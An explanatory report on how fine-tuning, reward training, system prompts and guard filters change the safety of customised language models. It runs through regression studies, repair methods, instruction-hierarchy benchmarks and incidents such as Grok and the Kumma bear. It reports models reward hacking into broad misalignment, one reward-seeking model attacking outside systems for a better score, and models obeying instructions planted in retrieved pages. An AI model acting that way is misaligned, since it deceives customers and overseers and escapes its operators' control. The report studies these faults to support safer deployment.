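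Broad hostility or deception looks much less likely for most downstream developers. In the clearest demonstrations, researchers planted knowledge of the loopholes, wrote tests that only a cheat could pass, or chose tasks because models could hack them. The experiment that left models to find loopholes on their own produced almost no broad misalignment. Training models to copy bad examples causes broad misalignment more reliably, but researchers usually built those datasets around the flaw. In the coding data that Rajan examined, an AI reviewer judged about 7% of accepted solutions to be wrong, and these experiments don't show that so small a share would be enough to cause broad misalignment.

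The risk is higher for a company that, like Cursor, trains a large model at length with reinforcement learning and lets it act as an agent. The Kimi K2.5 result is mildly reassuring about Cursor, which used the same base model, but Cursor's training may well have been more extensive than the training in that result. Anthropic's 2026 result is the closest available warning for a company working at Cursor's scale.

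The code experiments may be a poor guide for the appliance shop, because none of them measured what happens when a satisfaction score rewards lying to customers. Making a false promise is closer to ordinary dishonesty than using a trick to make a test pass. But with a small model and a few hundred updates, the shop is far more likely to get a model that also invents delivery dates than one that is hostile to customers.

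## Does customisation damage the safety training already in the model?

Emergent misalignment begins with flawed examples or a flawed reward, but customisation can also make a model less safe when the training data is sound. Suppose the appliance shop takes a model that refuses dangerous requests and fine-tunes it on a few thousand accurate, polite emails by its own staff, none of which mentions weapons, drugs or fraud. The tuned model may still comply with more dangerous requests than the original did. This loss of safe behaviour that the model had before customisation is called a safety regression.

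In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, going through each collection once. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share rated 5, the most harmful.

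| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

In every case, safety weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, so a developer who tests only a few kinds of request could miss much of the damage.

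Qi and colleagues suggested two causes of the damage. The model may forget its safety training as its weights adapt to new data, or training that always favours a helpful answer may conflict with refusing. Neither idea explains why one pass through harmless data is enough to cause the damage.

### Safety training that stops after a few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gives a more specific explanation. Standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The model learns to open with something like "I can't help with that", and the rest of the refusal follows. The training has much less effect on what the model writes after a cooperative opening.

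Let $p$ be the probability that the model opens cooperatively when it receives a dangerous request, and $q$ the probability that it then goes on to give the dangerous answer. The share of harmful replies is $pq$. With invented numbers:

| Safety training | $p$ | $q$ | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, before fine-tuning | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Shallow, after fine-tuning | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
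| Deep, after fine-tuning | 30% | 10% | 3% |

Nearly all of the shop's emails open cooperatively, with thanks or an offer of help. Fine-tuning on them may make such openings more likely in general, which would raise $p$ for dangerous requests too. If the safety training is shallow, little else prevents the model from complying with those requests.

A model's maker can train safety behaviour to reach deeper into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the individual tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. These measurements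 were taken before any customer fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the effect would survive it.

### Why some harmless datasets do more damage

Harmless datasets vary widely in how much they affect a model's safety. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 on four such datasets, covering medicine, Python code, science subjects and Singaporean culture. They asked each model 5,000 harmful questions. The medical data raised Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers from 4.4% to 15.3%, while the Singapore data left it almost unchanged at 4.1%.

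The researchers traced the difference to answer structure, identity and role-play. GPT-4 had written the Singapore answers, which used clear itemised lists, and thousands of them contained a phrase such as "as an AI". The medical prompts, by contrast, told the model to act as a medical professional. The researchers then varied these features and trained Llama-3 again.

| Training data | Unsafe answers |
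|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Medical, original | 15.3% |
| Medical, answers rewritten as lists | 4.5% |
| Medical, rewritten as lists, no role | 3.0% |
| Singapore, original | 4.1% |
| Singapore, answers rewritten plainly | 3.1% |
| Singapore, plain, AI phrases removed | 39.3% |
| Singapore, plain, AI phrases removed, told to be a tourist guide | 64.2% |

The result in the last row is surprising for a dataset about Singapore. It depends heavily on the base model, since the same data raised Qwen2's rate only from 4.1% to 6.4%. Rewriting the Python answers as lists even made Qwen2 slightly less safe.

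The choice of rewriting model, rather than the lists, may have protected Llama-3. A safety-trained Llama model rewrote the medical answers, so they probably read more like something Llama-3 would have written itself. Training changes a model less when the model already assigns the answer a high probability, which is also the proposed explanation for inoculation prompting. Li, Chen and colleagues recommend training data written by well-aligned models for a similar reason.

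The shop's emails look risky on all three counts because people wrote them in plain prose, the emails never mention AI, and the shop might well add "You are Anna from customer service" to every prompt.

The same team tested whether five open reward models could identify the safer training data by having them score the original and rewritten medical answers. Four scored the rewritten version lower in most cases (59% to 86%), although training on it produced safer models. The fifth, InternLM2, scored the rewritten version higher 92% of the time, but it had the lowest RewardBench score of the five.

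Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that reward models often fail to reflect human preferences about safety. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because every answer in it was harmless. The best reward model on *RewardBench 2* did very well on that benchmark's safety questions, so a reward model can be good at recognising a dangerous reply and still be poor at predicting how a harmless one will affect a model trained on it. The scores were still of some use, since Llama-3 was safer after training on the 4,000 highest-scoring medical answers than on the 4,000 lowest, whichever reward model scored them.

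### A medical model with an uncertain starting point

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous questions, many phrased as if a clinician or toxicologist were asking. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer contained unsafe medical content, and its judgments matched human labels on 91% of a 200-question sample.

| Model | Starting point, as the study lists it | Unsafe answers |
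|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained only | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Safety-trained by Meta | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.8% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% |

The jump from 1.6% to 61.2%, which the researchers present as their clearest case of damage, is weak evidence until somebody confirms which model UltraMedical was built from. UltraMedical scores within two points of the pretrained-only model, so either its medical training removed nearly all of Meta's safety training, or its builders started from the pretrained-only version and there was no safety training to lose. The 4.8% model shows that medical training can leave most of the safety training in place.

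Aloe-Beta's developers started from a model without safety training and included safety examples in their medical training data. This more than halved the rate of unsafe answers, but the rate was still about 15 times that of Meta's own safety-trained model. Developers who can choose their base model would probably do better to preserve good safety training than to try to rebuild it.

### Ten tuned models and a sample from Hugging Face

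*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten published tuned models with the models they were built from. The tuned models specialised in subjects such as medicine, finance, maths, programming and Russian. Each model received 1,000 harmful requests in disguise, for example as role-play. A request counted as a successful attack if a judge model labelled the reply unsafe and the reply contained no explicit refusal.

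The average success rate rose from 44.5% before customisation to 53.8% after it, and nine of the ten models got worse. A Chinese-language version of Phi-4-mini for reasoning and science rose from 25.7% to 58.0%. Without that model, the average increase falls from 9.3 points to 6.8. A second judge put the average for the untuned models at 17.0% instead of 44.5%, but the team reports the comparison with the tuned models for the first judge only.

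The model that became safer was Vikhr, a Russian-language version of Llama-3.2-1B. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested a Vikhr version of the same base model with different questions and judges, and also found it safer than its base. So harmless customisation can improve safety, and the improvement is probably not a fluke of one test.

Han and Takahashi started with about 2,700 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share open models. All were derived from four small base models. A keyword filter cut the list roughly in half. A language model then scored how well each remaining model's page described its task, method, data and safety, and they picked a varied set by hand from the top scorers. They deliberately kept some models whose builders had trained them on harmful data or removed their refusals.

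This selection could bias the result either way. People who document their models well may also be more careful, which would make customisation look safer than it usually is, while the intentionally unsafe models make it look worse. Han and Takahashi say that their averages are not a rate for the whole site. The table gives average changes from the safety-trained starting model on a 0 to 100 scale, where higher is always better.

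| Skill | Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Resisting requests for cyber misuse | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Accepting harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The Llama column should exclude Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained-only model that nobody has customised. The other seven models lost an average of 3.1 points on harmful requests. One model that lost 14.2 points accounts for most of that, and the remaining six lost 1.25 points on average.

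The Qwen column hides changes in opposite directions. A version customised for function calling became 18 points better at resisting harmful requests and 30 points worse at accepting harmless ones. A builder who tested it only on dangerous questions would see a large safety gain, but the model had mainly become more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

Small differences here mean little. Three judge models labelled each reply and all three agreed only 22% of the time.

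### Does reward training do less damage?

Qi's team and the team of Li and Chen both used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning might damage safety training less, because it strengthens replies the model wrote itself rather than training it to imitate someone else's writing, and because a KL penalty can keep it close to the base model.

But the penalty in the first section's formula is an average over the developer's own prompts. If those are all customer emails, the model's answers to dangerous requests can change without increasing the penalty. The reward may also directly make refusals less likely. If a customer asks how to disable her kettle's automatic cut-off, the shop's satisfaction judge would probably score clear instructions above a refusal, and training with that reward would make the model less likely to refuse. Training on staff emails that decline such requests would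 have the opposite effect.

The published models don't settle the question. Han and Takahashi chose models to cover a variety of training methods, including supervised, preference-based and reward-based ones, but the models also differ in task and data. A fair test would train two copies of one safety-trained model on the same task, one by each method, until they did it equally well, then ask both the same dangerous questions. Without a result like that, using rewards is not a good reason for a developer to skip safety tests. Anthropic's reward-seeking model, which attacked outside systems for a better score, is a warning against assuming that reward training does little damage.

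### Mixing in refusals and limiting the changes

The simplest remedy is to add examples of harmful requests with refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose harmfulness rate had risen from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset. The rate was 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. Adding 500 examples thus prevented a little under half of the increase, and adding 1,000 did no better. The researchers expected a gap to remain because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback for the original safety training, while they were adding only supervised examples.

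Another approach is to restrict how training changes the weights. Many developers already use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights, trains two narrow matrices, and then adds their product to the originals. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, but it doesn't by itself preserve a model's safety training. Li, Chen and colleagues used LoRA throughout, including in the run that ended with 64.2% unsafe answers.

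Gentler training seems to preserve more of a model's safety training. When Qi's team trained Llama-2 with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the official recipe, the harmfulness rate generally rose further. Extra passes through the data did not necessarily raise it, possibly because an overfitted model also becomes less able to answer harmful requests competently.

If the damage happens mostly in the first few tokens, a developer can protect those tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes a fine-tuning loss that restrains changes to them. The shop's model could then learn the refund rules in the body of an email while its openings changed little. The method might suit the email better than the one-word label, because the label's first token is the whole answer.

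A developer could also add a KL penalty that covers harmful prompts as well as its own prompts. Qi and colleagues suggest that the licence for an open model might require such a penalty. This would fill the gap in the shop's penalty, but the shop would have to collect the harmful prompts and run the base model on them.

### Repairing a model afterwards

Developers can try to restore safety to a model they have tuned themselves or downloaded already tuned. Behrouzi and colleagues' method, NeST, works on individual neurons, the units inside the network. The researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the original base model, find the neurons whose activity best separates the two, and group those that respond alike. They then freeze the rest of the tuned model and train one shared adjustment per group, using harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless questions paired with helpful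 answers. On the ten base models, this meant training about 400,000 numbers on average, compared with 7.6 billion for full fine-tuning.

NeST lowered the average attack success rate on the ten downstream models from 53.8% to 0.8%, with no model above 1.6%. The original base models averaged 44.5%, so NeST in effect gives each model new safety training rather than only restoring what customisation had removed.

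NeST's side effects are less clear. It lowered average scores on the base models from 61.2% to 60.3% on school maths, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on a broad knowledge test. The treated models wrongly refused only 0.9% of harmless prompts, but those prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. A question about a safe morphine dose would be a harder test. These figures also don't measure whether a repaired medical model is still as good at medicine.

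Han and Takahashi's repair, SDA, needs no training. They average the base model's internal activity on harmful prompts, subtract the average on harmless ones, and scale the result to a direction $v$ of length 1. They then change selected weight matrices $W$ of the tuned model by

$$\Delta W=\lambda\,v\,(v^{\top}W).$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, the part of each matrix's output that points along $v$ becomes 20% larger, and the rest stays the same. Finding $v$ takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, and the developer can reuse it for every model built on the same base model.

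### Who has tested the repairs

The 0.8% figure comes from the team that developed NeST. On the base models, they also tried a different collection of attacks, which gave 1.5%, and a different judge, which gave 3.9%. An outside team might still choose harder requests or look for other kinds of damage.

Repair methods often work less well when other teams use them. Behrouzi and colleagues tried two earlier methods on the untuned base models, where attacks succeeded 44.5% of the time. Circuit Breaker lowered that rate to 27.1% with its original training set-up, but raised it to 61.9% when Behrouzi's team added their own training prompts. SN-Tune raised it to 50.4%.

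Han and Takahashi ran a similar comparison on their eight Llama models, using SafetyLock and RESTA. SafetyLock adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, and RESTA adds a fixed set of changes to its weights. The figures are changes in points from the unrepaired models.

| Repair | Resisting harmful requests | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
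| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SDA | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

The SafetyLock paper reported a fall in harmful responses from about 60% to under 1%, in models tuned on toxic data for the study. This doesn't contradict the results in the table, but a developer who downloads an ordinary model should expect results closer to those in the table. All three methods raised average resistance to harmful requests above that of the original safety-trained model, but SafetyLock also caused many more refusals of harmless requests.

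These outside tests aren't neutral either, because both teams were promoting their own methods and had little reason to find the best settings for a rival's. Han and Takahashi do report that their own method, SDA, lowered the overall score of three of the eight Llama models, including Vikhr, which had been safer than its base model before the attempted repair.

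## Can prompts and filters constrain the model instead?

Developers who never change a model's weights can't cause the safety regressions that fine-tuning causes. Most downstream developers probably train nothing and just write a system prompt, perhaps adding a guard model. The appliance shop could do the same with a page of instructions about refunds and a filter that checks each reply before it goes out.

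### How a system prompt steers a model

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the preceding text, including the system prompt. If the model gives reply $y$ to email $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ when there is no system prompt, then adding a system prompt $s$ makes that probability $\pi(y\mid s,x)$, with the same weights.

Suppose the shop's model is ten times as likely to answer the kettle email honestly as to make the false promise. Suppose also that adding the line "Never promise anything that the order record does not show" to the prompt raises that ratio to a thousand to one. This is a large improvement, but a prompt only shifts probabilities, so the model would still make about 100 false promises over 100,000 such emails.

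Model makers label each message with the role of whoever wrote it, such as system, developer or user, and train their models to treat some roles as more authoritative than others. For two models released in October 2025, OpenAI collected examples of these roles in conflict and trained the models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). Models learn to follow this ranking through training, so they can fail to follow it, as with any other learned behaviour.

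Researchers disagree about how much system prompts achieve. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of their claims, cites some who praise prompts as faster and cheaper than fine-tuning for customising a model. It also cites studies in which fine-tuning did better or the prompt had no measurable effect. Long prompts also make a model slower and more expensive to run.

### Whose instruction wins

OpenAI publishes its intended ranking in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither developers nor users can override a small set of hard rules, such as not helping someone make a bomb. Everything else is a default. A developer or user can change the model's tone with a hint, but can change its commitment to truthfulness only with an explicit instruction. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and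 end users.

The shop's instructions therefore rank between the model maker's and the customer's. The shop can restrict the model to questions about appliances, and a customer can ask for a shorter answer within that limit. If a customer asks for a poem about the sea, the model should politely refuse.

OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. Training can lag behind changes to the document and can't cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere, as the CoinRun agents did when researchers moved the coin.

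### How well models obey

Models from 2024 often ignored the ranking. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models contradictory formatting rules, such as answering only in English and only in French, and found that the models did not reliably favour the system prompt. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites obedience rates of 47.0% for GPT-4o and 20.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when instructions conflicted. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) found that claims of authority or expertise in the text influenced models more strongly than the ranking did. A customer who introduced herself as a consumer lawyer might therefore have persuaded the shop's model to ignore its refund policy.

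Newer models do much better, though the tests differ too much to measure the improvement. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, running each scenario five times. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. The average success rate was 96.6% on requests that didn't conflict with the prompt, so most of the failures come from the conflict itself. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company with an interest in such weaknesses. Each scenario has only one user message, so the results don't show what happens late in a long conversation.

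Obedience depended heavily on what the system prompt asked for:

| Instruction in the system prompt | Average obedience |
|---|---|
| Stay on a permitted topic | 97.1% |
| Use a tool only on permitted targets | 91.5% |
| Don't use one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Keep specified details when reporting a record | 68.7% |
| Don't use any tools | 53.2% |

The last failure has a simple fix. If the model should never issue refunds, the developer can leave out the refund tool instead of telling the model not to use it.

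On a set of direct requests to break a rule, telling models to ignore attempts to override the rule raised their average obedience to it from 78.3% to 93.2%. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the average to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. Scores may have dropped without models breaking the original rule more often, because they now also had to give the prescribed refusal to pass.

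Models were less reliable when the conflicting instruction was in material they had looked up, such as a web page or a file. On average, they followed the original task 69.6% of the time. Nova 2 Lite, which AWS customers can train with their own rewards, scored 77.7% on conflicts with users but only 32.6% on conflicts with looked-up material. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised Grok 4.20 from 31.0% to 88.9% but left Qwen 3 235B near 5%. Developers can't assume that a warning that protects one base model will protect another.

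### Long lists of rules

System prompts tend to grow because developers add a rule after each complaint. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how well models follow the rules as the list gets longer. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a required first word, a fixed number of paragraphs, and lists of words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule, and the table shows how often an essay obeyed all of them.

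| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Part of the decline occurs because a longer list gives the model more rules to break. A model with an independent 99% chance of following each of 80 rules would follow all of them in only 45% of essays. But Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all 40 rules in 24% of essays, compared with the roughly 77% expected if it had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten. Adding rules therefore also seems to make the model less likely to follow each one.

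The shop will probably get somewhat better results. Every rule in the experiment applied to every essay, while the shop's rule about electric shocks matters in only a few emails. A single missing word also counted as a failure, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, an earlier study that Eliav cites, which tested 20 models with up to 500 rules, also found that compliance falls as rules are added. Changing the layout of the rules, for example from plain text to a bulleted list, made no consistent difference. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others.

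Checking obedience is harder for some rules than for others. A program can check a word limit by counting, but *The Compliance Gap* points out that following an instruction about process, such as reading each file individually, leaves no trace in the output. If the shop tells its model to look up the order before replying, a reply written without the lookup may read the same, so the shop has to inspect the log of tool calls.

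A judge model may not be a good tester either. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, judges tended to prefer the reply that followed the user. On one group of examples with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used such a judge to compare two prompts could choose the one the model obeys less.

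### Grok's two faults in July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code that feeds into Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok began posting Nazi references, sometimes unprompted, and xAI paused the chatbot's replies the next evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI said the language model itself had not changed. In its account, the update brought outdated code into use for 16 hours, and that code made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. The code also gave Grok instructions that xAI had not intended, including one about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. xAI removed the code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

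On this account, the written instructions failed because the model received text the company didn't mean to send, and testing didn't catch the change before it reached the public. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts more of the blame on how the model handled its input. Two months earlier, Grok had made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans after another change, which xAI blamed on an employee who bypassed its code review. xAI trains its own models, but any developer whose software assembles a prompt from several pieces could also send text it didn't intend to.

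Later in July, xAI described a different fault in its new model, Grok 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model's reasoning included both that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had made it. The model therefore searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that.

Here the main failure was that the model misread the question. xAI's statement does not mention any instruction to look up Musk's views. Testing also failed, because an ordinary question triggered the behaviour and xAI only dealt with it after release. The company then changed the system prompt, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) includes the new text.

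### The Kumma bear

Kumma was a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested the bear and three other toys for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025).

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that Kumma told the testers how to find and light matches and talked in depth about sex. The testers acknowledged that a child would be unlikely to use the word "kink" or ask follow-up questions as an adult would. But they were surprised that the bear kept introducing new explicit topics itself, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025).

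FoloToy temporarily stopped selling all its products and began auditing their safety, according to *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. OpenAI suspended FoloToy from its service. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes a statement from OpenAI that its ban on endangering or sexualising minors applies to every developer who uses its models.

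Testing clearly failed, since outsiders found the problem by talking to the toy. Without the bear's system prompt, nobody outside FoloToy can tell whether the instructions were inadequate or the model failed to follow good ones. The case also shows a limit of inherited safety training. Explaining how to light a match is harmless to most adults, so there is little reason to train a general-purpose model to refuse. The toymaker has to make sure the model treats the user as a small child.

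### Guard models that read a policy

A guard model could have checked the bear's answers before the bear spoke them. A traditional guard model learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, not from the written policy behind the labels, so a developer who changes the policy has to relabel examples and retrain. Meta's Llama Guard models, for example, follow fixed lists of hazards (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, 2026). Such a list is unlikely to include advice on lighting matches, and even less likely to include an unauthorised voucher for a kettle.

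OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead check text against a plain-English policy that the developer supplies. The model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict, and the developer can read that reasoning, revise the policy and try again without training anything. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to label posts about cheating. OpenAI also publishes ready-made policies for products that teenagers use, covering subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic role-play.

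OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once. It counted a verdict as correct only if the model matched the right label under every policy.

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

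Accuracy on each individual policy is higher than these figures. Hypothetically, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five policies, or about 93% if there were ten, assuming independent errors. On two public test sets that used one set of rules, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. Still, a developer who pastes ten policies into one prompt should expect at least one wrong label quite often.

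*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that avoids some of this problem by first choosing the relevant policy from a tree and then judging the text against that policy alone. Its developers report 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases and a combined time of about a quarter of a second for both steps. Outside teams have not yet confirmed these results, and a guard model can do worse on unfamiliar policies. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), one guard model for images had an F1 score of 62.5 on the policy families that the benchmark uses for training and 39.5 on new definitions.

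OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its own reasoning models, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all the computing. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs a small, fast classifier on every message and sends only the messages it flags to the slower model. People who try to evade a filter will get past it more often than ordinary tests suggest.

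### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Let through | 50 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The filter misses 50 harmful messages and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags (about 9%) are correct. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because this filter classifies about 99.0% of all messages correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly.

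If $p$ is the share of messages that are harmful, $c$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless messages that it flags, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}.$$

When $p$ is small, $f$ matters much more than $c$. Catching every harmful message would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through similar cases and advises developers to report this share for a range of plausible $p$, because they rarely know the true value. It also suggests checking only high-stakes moments, where harmful messages are more common.

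OpenAI's two-stage arrangement also helps. Suppose the service sends the 10,940 flagged messages to a slower model that confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. It would then block about 900 harmful messages and 500 harmless ones, so about 64% of blocks would be correct. The slower model would read only 1.1% of the traffic. But it would also clear some harmful messages that the first stage had caught, so the number getting through would rise from 50 to about 98.

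The original filter stops 950 harmful messages but wrongly blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so it is worth having if letting a harmful message through is more than about 10.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A toymaker would probably accept that trade, since a wrongly blocked sentence only makes the bear change the subject. For the shop, a blocked reply leaves a customer waiting for help. The shop could send flagged replies to an employee instead of blocking them, but the employee would have to read about ten harmless replies for every harmful one.

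### Quick repairs and their limits

Speed is the best argument for prompts and filters. A developer who tunes a model has to prepare data, train and test again before releasing a fix. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI first responded with a new system prompt, which it could deploy sooner than it could restore the older model. xAI also responded with a new prompt when Grok 4 searched for Musk's views.

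The same speed makes it easy to release a mistake. A new prompt can reach every user at once, and nothing forces the developer to test it first, as Grok's first fault showed. Developers should rerun their tests after adding even one sentence, since DeepSeek V3.1 did far worse once its prompt included a scripted refusal.

Leaving the base model intact preserves its safety training and makes it easier to switch models. When a supplier retires a model, developers lose its fine-tuned versions too, but they can move a prompt to the replacement in minutes. They still have to test the prompt on the new model, because models respond very differently to the same wording.

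Prompts and filters don't give the model a skill it lacks. A filter can block a bad reply, but it can't write a better one. After reward training, OpenPipe's small email assistant did better than any model the team had only prompted.

Like the judge in the shop's first grader, a guard model that reads only the email can't tell whether a promise is true. Ordinary software can solve this by comparing any promised delivery or voucher with the order record and holding the reply if they don't match. The software may still need a model to find the promise in the text.

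## Which checks catch a faulty layer, and who must run them?

Comparing each reply with the order record can stop a false promise from reaching a customer, but by then the shop has paid to train a model that makes false promises. Finding the fault in the grader before training would be cheaper. OpenAI advises developers to test the grader on a few answers whose correct ranking their experts already know. Researchers have turned a similar idea into a metric and tested whether it helps people choose better rewards.

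### Comparing rankings before training

The number is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A trajectory is one complete run of an agent, which for the shop means one reply. A person ranks some pairs of trajectories, the developer works out how the reward function ranks the same pairs, and the coefficient is

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

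Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (full agreement).

The shop's first grader ranked the false promise (B) first, the honest reply (A) second and the curt refund (C) last. Suppose the staff rank A first, C second and B last. Their ranking matches the grader's on one pair, A above C, and differs on the other two, so the coefficient is $(1-2)/3$, or −0.33. Ranking these three replies would have taken the staff a few minutes and given them enough evidence to reject the grader.

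A high coefficient is less informative than a low one. For example, a driving reward might give 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks that gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The reward orders the other five pairs correctly, so the coefficient is 0.67, which looks good. But the reversed pair determines whether an unsafe car sets out. The risk-tolerance check of Knox and colleagues tests for this fault. A developer should therefore read the reversed pairs as well as the score.

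The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. All of them could consult an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and watch the clips.

| What else participants saw | Chose the better reward | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The coefficient for each | 93% | 1.96 |
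| The coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants also tended to finish sooner with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant and leaves out the time an expert would need to make the ranking. The researchers generated the ranking from the task's own measure of success instead of asking a real expert, so it had none of the mistakes and disagreements that real staff would introduce.

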